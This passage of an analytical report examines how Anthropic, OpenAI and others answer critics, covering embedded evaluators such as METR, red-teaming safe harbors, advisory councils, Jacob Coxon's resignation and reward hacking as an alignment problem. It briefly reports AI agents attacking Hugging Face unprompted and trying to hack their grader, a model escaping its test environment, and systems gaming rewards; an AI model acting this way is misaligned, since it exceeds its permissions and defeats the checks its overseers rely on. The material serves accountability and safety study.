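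OpenAI's worry about Musk was probably sincere. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's attempts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Even so, a magistrate judge had limited OpenAI's search for evidence in August 2025, ruling that inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company would have to wait (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). That ruling did not decide whether the subpoenas to the non-profits were proper.

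Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking out. He agreed that Musk was out to harm the company but said there were many productive ways to engage on SB 53.

A critic's funding can be relevant. Monsanto's hidden role in the glyphosate papers mattered because regulators had relied on the papers being independent. But people could judge SB 53 without relying on Encode's independence, because anyone could read the bill. OpenAI had also made substantive arguments about the bill, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this would gut the law, and Kwon called it harmonisation. Since then, OpenAI has dealt with the law more directly. In February 2026 it denied a watchdog's allegation that it had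 broken SB 53 by releasing a new coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). By August it was asking the state to add rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

AI companies also face accusations about their own motives. On 14 October 2025, four days after Calvin told his story, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

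Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to 404 Media, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and compared it to something from a fairy tale. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in the company.

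Although a company can favour rules that hurt its competitors, SB 53 would be a strange way to suppress start-ups because, as Amodei points out, it does not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's accusation also helped his own side. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls it a convenient line for people who want faster AI development. Even if Anthropic stood to gain from its warnings, that would not show whether they were true.

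Three months after this exchange, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own complaint about language reminiscent of religion and science fiction. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei was partly trying to distance himself from attacks of this kind. If so, he was protecting Anthropic's standing by accusing more pessimistic critics of the same thing others had accused Anthropic of.

### Limits on employees

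Employees can learn which objections are welcome without anyone forbidding the rest. Many companies have principles for responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency. An employee who thinks a model treats women unfairly can appeal to the principle of fairness, but one who thinks the company should not build the model at all may have no principle to appeal to. One satirical paper illustrates this gap by describing a system that was fair, accountable and transparent but turned old people into "high-nutrient slurry". Scholars of organisations use the term "discursive closure" when an official standard legitimises a narrow range of criticism and tacitly rules out the rest. They propose a "licence to critique", or deliberate permission to raise concerns that the standard does not list.

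In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives employees this licence or takes it away. They cite Gebru's departure as a sign that technology companies tolerate only limited direct ethical criticism. Companies were reluctant to let the researchers watch real discussions, so the researchers had existing teams play a card game and then asked the players how it differed from discussions at work. Two teams came from an American technology multinational and one from a European streaming company. For comparison, the researchers recruited activists who campaign about policing and prison technology.

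In the game, one card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that name a user or an event, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what could go wrong. Each of the four teams played for 90 minutes. Fifteen of the sixteen players then gave individual interviews, which lasted 34 minutes on average.

Company employees said concerns were rejected as out of "scope", often without anyone arguing that they were mistaken. Some engineers dismissed problems as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions quickly turned to technical fixes, and harms that nobody could measure were harder to deal with. One participant said colleagues ignored objections to the climate impact of large language models because they had instructions to use the models. Another said her company's internal ethics tools included specific questions, such as whether a system used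 protected demographic information, but focused less on effects on society beyond its platform. Of the study's examples, hers comes closest to showing an official procedure narrowing a discussion.

People also adjusted what they said to their audience. One employee discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group but job losses to AI with only some of them. During the game, another talked about worker exploitation and surveillance software on company laptops, but said she would not do so in front of managers. A woman who had heard that she was "too negative" at work was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. But members of the one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. Some of the activists, who had no manager to worry about, still doubted their right to criticise AI because they lacked technical training.

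These interviews fit the theory of discursive closure, but sixteen people are too few to show how common such experiences are, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from them. They also did not compare companies with and without ethical principles, and deadlines and hierarchy would probably narrow the discussion in both. Official procedures can widen discussion, since earlier research they cite found that a fairness checklist could support employees who feared being seen as troublemakers. The game seemed unlikely to change any products, but it helped some players discover which colleagues shared their concerns.

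### Silence

A company's silence is harder to document than a rebuttal. Readers can compare a rebuttal with the original criticism, as Mowshowitz did with Amodei's essay, but a researcher studying silence first has to establish that the criticism reached someone who could have answered it. Objections that employees decide not to raise in meetings are also hard to document, because they leave no record.

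Encode and OpenAI may disagree about whether OpenAI answered Encode. Encode formally objected to OpenAI's subpoena and handed over no documents, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says lawyers for the two sides had civil and professional exchanges, and the period for gathering evidence then closed. Both accounts could be true if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent its objection.

It is even harder to show that a company ignores one kind of critic more than another, because a researcher would need a list of everyone who wrote to it. The company has those records, but outsiders hear mostly from critics who publicise that they got no reply. Those critics tend to have press contacts or a large following, so the public record probably misses many of the people companies find easiest to ignore.

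## How AI companies give some critics access and standing

AI companies give some outsiders inside access, which goes far beyond a reply. In August 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, began eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is more of an examiner than most of the critics in earlier sections, because it doesn't campaign against AI companies. But a company that gives an outsider this much access accepts the outsider as competent to judge it, which gives the outsider more standing than an answer to a letter would.

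The company also shapes the judgement in advance by choosing the evaluator, agreeing on the subject and the time available, and deciding which information stays confidential. Afterwards, it usually publishes its own account of the result.

### Who gets invited

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talking to the AI company Hugging Face. None of these organisations represents data workers, artists or people harmed by chatbots. That is unsurprising if the job is to find out what an unreleased model can do, but it means that such critics need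 another way to gain access.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks of work, though it used Anthropic's models for free. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

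Refusing payment does not settle whether an evaluator is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

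Few people know how to test these models, and many of them know each other, so any competent evaluator might have such ties. The evaluators' lack of authority is harder to excuse. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic has since signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Breaking that pledge would be embarrassing, but a company might be able to replace an evaluator with a friendlier one without breaking it.

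### What evaluators test and for how long

Companies usually report the results of outside tests in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, states that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the earlier Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. METR has focused on AI research and development, particularly whether a model could automate or greatly accelerate it.

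| Anthropic model, 2026 | Outside body | Subject | What the evaluator had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | AI research and development | Remote access to the model; 38 hard software tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber attacks | Cyber ranges |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | AI research and development | Ten business days of remote access; scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview |
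| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | AI research and development | Ten business days of remote access; five tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | AI research and development | Remote access; a questionnaire and an interview |

METR had ten working days to examine Mythos 5, a short time given that the model can work for days on a single task. METR (2026) said that its tasks could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, and that it would need to develop more hard ones. It relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was probably unable to automate projects lasting several weeks.

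Access can narrow the questions an evaluator asks, as in the Opus 5.5 evaluation. METR investigated whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or assess whether the model was aligned. METR may well have preferred this subject, since it specialises in measuring what models can do. But a reader who sees only that an independent body examined Opus 5.5 could easily assume that the evaluation covered compliance and alignment too.

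The contents list of the 5.1 system card gives some idea of which other risks get outside attention. Besides METR's subject, it has headings for outside tests of cyber misuse safeguards and of prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. It has no such heading under child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or political bias. These four subjects, plus social bias and elections, take up about 13 pages, compared with 49 for alignment and 27 for the model's welfare. The people who rate and attack the model during its development get one paragraph, in which Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces, but names nobody outside the company who checks this.

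Other developers' choices looked similar in 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed METR as an outside tester for autonomous capabilities, Apollo Research for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. When Google released Gemini 3, it mentioned the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo among its outside testers. Both lists lean towards catastrophic risks and security rather than discrimination or AI's effects on work.

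A company could defend this division by pointing out that only an invited evaluator can test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, while anyone with an account can test a released chatbot for bias. Page counts may also differ because some tests need more explanation than others. But the argument about access holds only if outsiders can run their own tests without being penalised, and the companies' terms of use often make that difficult.

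### What evaluators may publish

METR has worked for Anthropic under at least three kinds of agreement. Under one, METR drafts summaries for system cards, Anthropic may review and edit them, and METR approves the final text. Under another, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions. The review relies entirely on the internal version of the risk report.

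Under the third agreement, the evaluators who worked inside Anthropic saw much more. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company gave up its veto over their findings but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

Anthropic used the right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR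 considered this figure very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders could hardly have produced such an estimate without access to the internal records it drew on, but readers must take much of it on trust. Shortly before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor would benefit from reading about a training method. But a company could also cite trade secrets to remove something embarrassing, and only the evaluator could tell whether that had happened.

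In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection. An accountant can audit a company's books because accountants agree on how to keep them, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that people are talking about verification and auditing too soon. If experts are still working out what counts as evidence, researchers outside the arrangement need to see the evidence too.

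### When the evaluator disagrees

Access has not prevented METR from publishing unfavourable results. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research. In a review published that May, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions badly framed. It also cited its earlier finding that people are poor at answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

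METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR published the original review alongside a second one covering revisions it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

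In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again disagreed with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low. They show that METR can embarrass Anthropic, but not what METR or Anthropic would do if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release.

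Companies can also make an evaluator's findings sound more reassuring than they are. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with its own view that the model remained well below its engineers' level. The sentence was accurate, but it left out that METR could not find the upper limit of what the model could do.

### Researchers without an invitation

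Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who mention self-harm. She has to pose as a teenager and try to get harmful answers, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could close her account during the study, and she might worry about a lawsuit if she published.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test AI systems in good faith, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming), and who follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also wanted companies to protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve them in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre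 and another group of colleagues also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaw, and a central body to pass each report on to every developer it affects, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

Companies have some reason to be cautious, because a person trying to extract instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and staff who read the conversation may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. Approving researchers in advance reduces this problem but brings back a gatekeeper, which may not be under the company's control.

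The programmes companies introduced after the first proposal were narrower. In August 2024 Anthropic offered researchers up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating a model's safeguards across many subjects. OpenAI ran a similar competition on biological questions in 2025, with an application process and a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre's proposal would have let the psychologist choose her own question, whereas these bounties pay outsiders to answer one the company has already chosen.

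### Advisory councils

Advisers can raise wider questions than evaluators, but they usually have less information and no test results to publish. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The objectors had influence because they worked at Google. Google dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it, so the other members lost their seats too.

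OpenAI set up a council on well-being in October 2025, after a family sued it over harm to a user. The eight members were mostly researchers and clinicians who study technology and mental health. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the members could advise but not decide. This arrangement is common; Green (2021) observes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that companies' ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects. A veto would give considerable power to people who are not liable for the consequences, but without one a council's influence depends on whether managers want its advice.

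Membership of a joint body can also give critics standing but little influence. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices, and civil society groups joined later. The human rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020. Green quotes its complaint that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

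### Grants and jobs

Companies can also pay critics to work on the problems they raise. In 2023 OpenAI offered $1 million, in ten equal grants, for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. Later that year it announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, including fellowships for graduate students. Anthropic has run a fellowship since 2024 in which its researchers mentor outsiders on safety projects. This money lets people do work they could not otherwise afford to do, but it also makes it easier to build a career on some subjects than on others.

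Hiring critics gives them more information than any grant would, but it also puts them under a manager. In 2018 Timnit Gebru co-wrote a well-known study showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Google hired her the same year. Her expertise on bias gave her a senior position there, but she still could not publish a paper on large language models over her managers' objections.

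In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied what happens to less famous employees in similar jobs. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave the perspective of the colleagues whom ethics staff have to persuade.

Those colleagues were mostly friendly. One interviewee said everyone told her they were happy to help. But she and others struggled to get products changed, because senior managers had given them little authority or money. Launch dates came first, so a problem that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, and ethics staff could rarely prove they had prevented a harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on in place of formal power.

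Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, meaning that a company's official policy has little connection with its daily practice or with the results. Because the company's procedures did not carry objections forward, individuals had to press them on their own, at considerable personal risk. The risks were worst for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is partly supposed to protect. Similarly, an earlier survey that the study cites found that 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

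The interviews are biased, since Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges. Reorganisations and deadlines frustrate engineers too, and the study does not compare ethics staff with other staff who ask for delays, such as security staff. But it may also have missed some of the worst experiences. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

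## How Anthropic and OpenAI answered a researcher's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon made his objection in public, unlike the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, who raised theirs inside their companies. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that helps to build its own successors. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but would not leave the race.

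### Coxon's job and his audience

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a vast amount of text. His work therefore made models more capable, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher.

Reports also differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies in total, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports him saying that four months were at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a claim that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said six weeks. Coxon should know the right figure, but he has a reason not to understate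 his experience.

Even six weeks would have been long enough for Coxon to learn what his colleagues feared, but it is a short time to judge how a company behaves under pressure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the race to make it do so later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still holds shares in OpenAI.

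By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

### The first replies

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc also quotes him admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Coxon had written that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. His estimate is also a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

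*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. He gave that warning the day before Coxon's posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), so it was not a reply to them.

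The companies' press offices said much less, and neither had an immediate comment for reporters. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Neither company's official response mentioned that senior staff agreed with Coxon.

Both companies' chief executives responded within the week. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped rivals would do the same. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on AI companies to slow down. He told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new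 developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies had joined his call by 14 September.

### Diagnosis, remedy and who decides

| | Coxon | Amodei in September | OpenAI's leaders and representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Companies are racing to build self-improving AI that could kill everyone | AI is already speeding up its own development, and safety work may fall behind | The world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI |
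| Remedy | Perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable | Slower progress without a halt | A possible voluntary slowdown, preferably with rivals |
| Who decides | Not private companies alone | Companies at first, with evaluators inside them, then governments | Companies, with independent auditors if the government does not regulate |

Amodei gave two reasons for writing his essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next ones, including at Anthropic. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

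Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained that people who warn of extinction rarely specify the hazard beyond the word "AI". Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack partly addresses this by describing what a group of agents did and what a more capable group might do. It is much less clear how such an attack would lead to human extinction.

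Amodei and Coxon largely agreed on the technical danger. But Amodei did not accept that Anthropic had behaved irresponsibly, and wrote that it had tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit. They also disagreed about the usual reason for racing. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Amodei thinks that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments might get the technology first.

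The two men differed most over the remedy. Coxon wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though Forlini (2026) objected that he had failed to say what people should do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about dangerous behaviour was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology, but that today's models would make an extra year or two valuable. This is a good argument for having more time, but not for preferring a slowdown to a temporary halt, because researchers could also study existing models during a halt. His case against stopping depends on his other claims, about authoritarian rivals and the benefits people would lose.

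On who decides, Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside it, and governments should require its competitors to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because a pact between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* mentions the same obstacle in connection with Altman's plan.

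According to paddo, Amodei accepted the diagnosis but proposed the opposite of what Coxon wanted and kept control for himself. Coxon was more generous, telling ABC News that Amodei's essay was "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". His satisfaction doesn't prove that Anthropic changed, but it is evidence against calling the two proposals opposites. Amodei declined a halt, but he did ask for outside authority in the form of laws and international agreements. Until those existed, Anthropic would set its own pace, watched by evaluators who could not stop it.

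### What the companies did next

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay, according to Amodei. But the idea of pacing was older than Coxon's posts. Anthropic co-founders had signed the July letter from AI companies' employees, which, as Lichtenberg notes, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Amodei's essay was nearly 4,000 words long (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), so Anthropic may well have been preparing it before Coxon posted anything. Coxon probably had more effect on the essay's timing and readership than on its proposals.

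In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

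This rejects Coxon's temporary ban more clearly than anything Amodei wrote in September. It also concedes more on authority, because a legal speed limit would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's refusal to pause depends heavily on that assumption.

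OpenAI had gone further on training before Coxon asked for anything. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The pause was only partial, judging by ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Still, it is wrong to claim that both companies declined to stop anything, and OpenAI cannot cite the pause as evidence that it listened to Coxon.

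Altman's later talk of slowing down also has a commercial explanation. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less by delaying its next model, especially if its rivals delay theirs.

The agreement with Coxon also did not settle how companies would treat critics who still worked for them. In October OpenAI defended firing safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI may have had good reason to fire them, but employees deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to the firings than to the friendly replies to Coxon, who had already left Anthropic.

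### Earlier resignations

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly one million for Sharma's, so Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

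OpenAI responded publicly to Leike's earlier resignation, contrary to paddo's claim that the companies had met earlier resignations with silence. Altman said that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company's leaders followed with a longer defence of its safety work. Hubinger went further than Altman by giving odds of extinction and admitting that his employer had no plan to prevent it.

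These admissions may have helped Coxon's posts spread, as paddo thinks. But the posts passed 100 million views overnight, and Hubinger replied in those same hours, so the thread may already have spread widely when he answered it. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, attributes the reach to an organised network of people worried about extinction. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so there was some planning. Such planning is common when someone resigns in protest, and it has no bearing on whether Coxon's colleagues shared his fears.

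Lichtenberg gives more weight to politics. Early in 2026, most people had come to oppose data centres, and the public was readier to hear bad news about AI. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so attracts more believers. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

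Comparing the three resignations cannot isolate one cause, because too much changed between February and September. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees had published their July letter, an election campaign was under way and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's case is still a counterexample to the claim that AI companies dismiss everyone who warns of extinction. Amodei had complained about "doomerism" in January, but eight months later he sided with a man whose warning many people would call doomerism. This case cannot show whether anyone senior would have answered the same posts if they had reached only a million views.

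### The elections, the share sales and other harms

In an analysis that ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press suggested that the companies hoped their warnings would win them public favour before the midterm elections and a reputation for caution before their share sales. They also seemed to want to write their own safety rules while the government had none.

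The warnings could serve those ends, but they were risky. Investors might take a company's fear of its own product as proof that the product is powerful, or they might not buy shares in a business that plans to slow down. President Trump also dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were once again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that already exist. She said military AI systems "are already used to kill people". In her view, the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance, war or uncontrolled hacking by their AI agents.

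Her case about hacking is weak, because Amodei made the attack on Hugging Face one of his two reasons for slowing down. She has a better case about war, since near the start of his September essay he lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, but not military use. Still, Anthropic was not avoiding the subject altogether, as it had fought publicly over surveillance and autonomous weapons earlier in the year.

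Data centres were an uncomfortable subject for the whole industry. In a poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried that electricity rates would rise. This gave the companies a motive to change the subject, but the poll came before Coxon's posts, so it cannot show that attention moved away from data centres. Even if it did, the experiment that Häggström cites suggests that concern about other harms need not have fallen.

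Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The record supports this. Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023, and in June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI. The 2026 elections and share sales cannot explain a position that Anthropic took three years earlier, though they may explain why the company argued for regulation so loudly that September. OpenAI's spokesperson instead cited the pause in training, which is evidence of caution but not of a wish for regulation. Neither reply answers Shoker, because a company can spend years sincerely asking for regulation and still prefer rules about future catastrophes to rules about weapons.

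## How an answered criticism becomes a standard alignment problem

Evan Hubinger could agree with Jacob Coxon within hours partly because Anthropic already had staff, tests and a written policy for the danger Coxon described, loss of control. It had become a canonical problem, one that a field treats as standard, with an agreed name, tests, funding and a place in introductory texts. Few criticisms become canonical problems, even when a company answers them.

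Criticisms that become standard alignment problems usually do so in steps. Someone restates a general worry as a behaviour that researchers can observe, and others build a test for it. A company writes the problem into its policy, so its staff have to check for it. Funders pay for more work, and course organisers teach the problem to newcomers. The order varies, and funding sometimes comes first. A company's choice matters most at the policy step, because a student can build a test and a foundation can pay for it, but until the law requires specific checks, only the company decides what it must check before releasing a model.

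### Reward hacking

Reward hacking has been through nearly all of these steps. A system hacks its reward when it earns the reward used to train it without doing the task its developers intended. The worry is much older than the name. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared intelligent machines to the magic in fables, which grants a wish exactly as worded. Wang quotes Wiener's fear that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines improved. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

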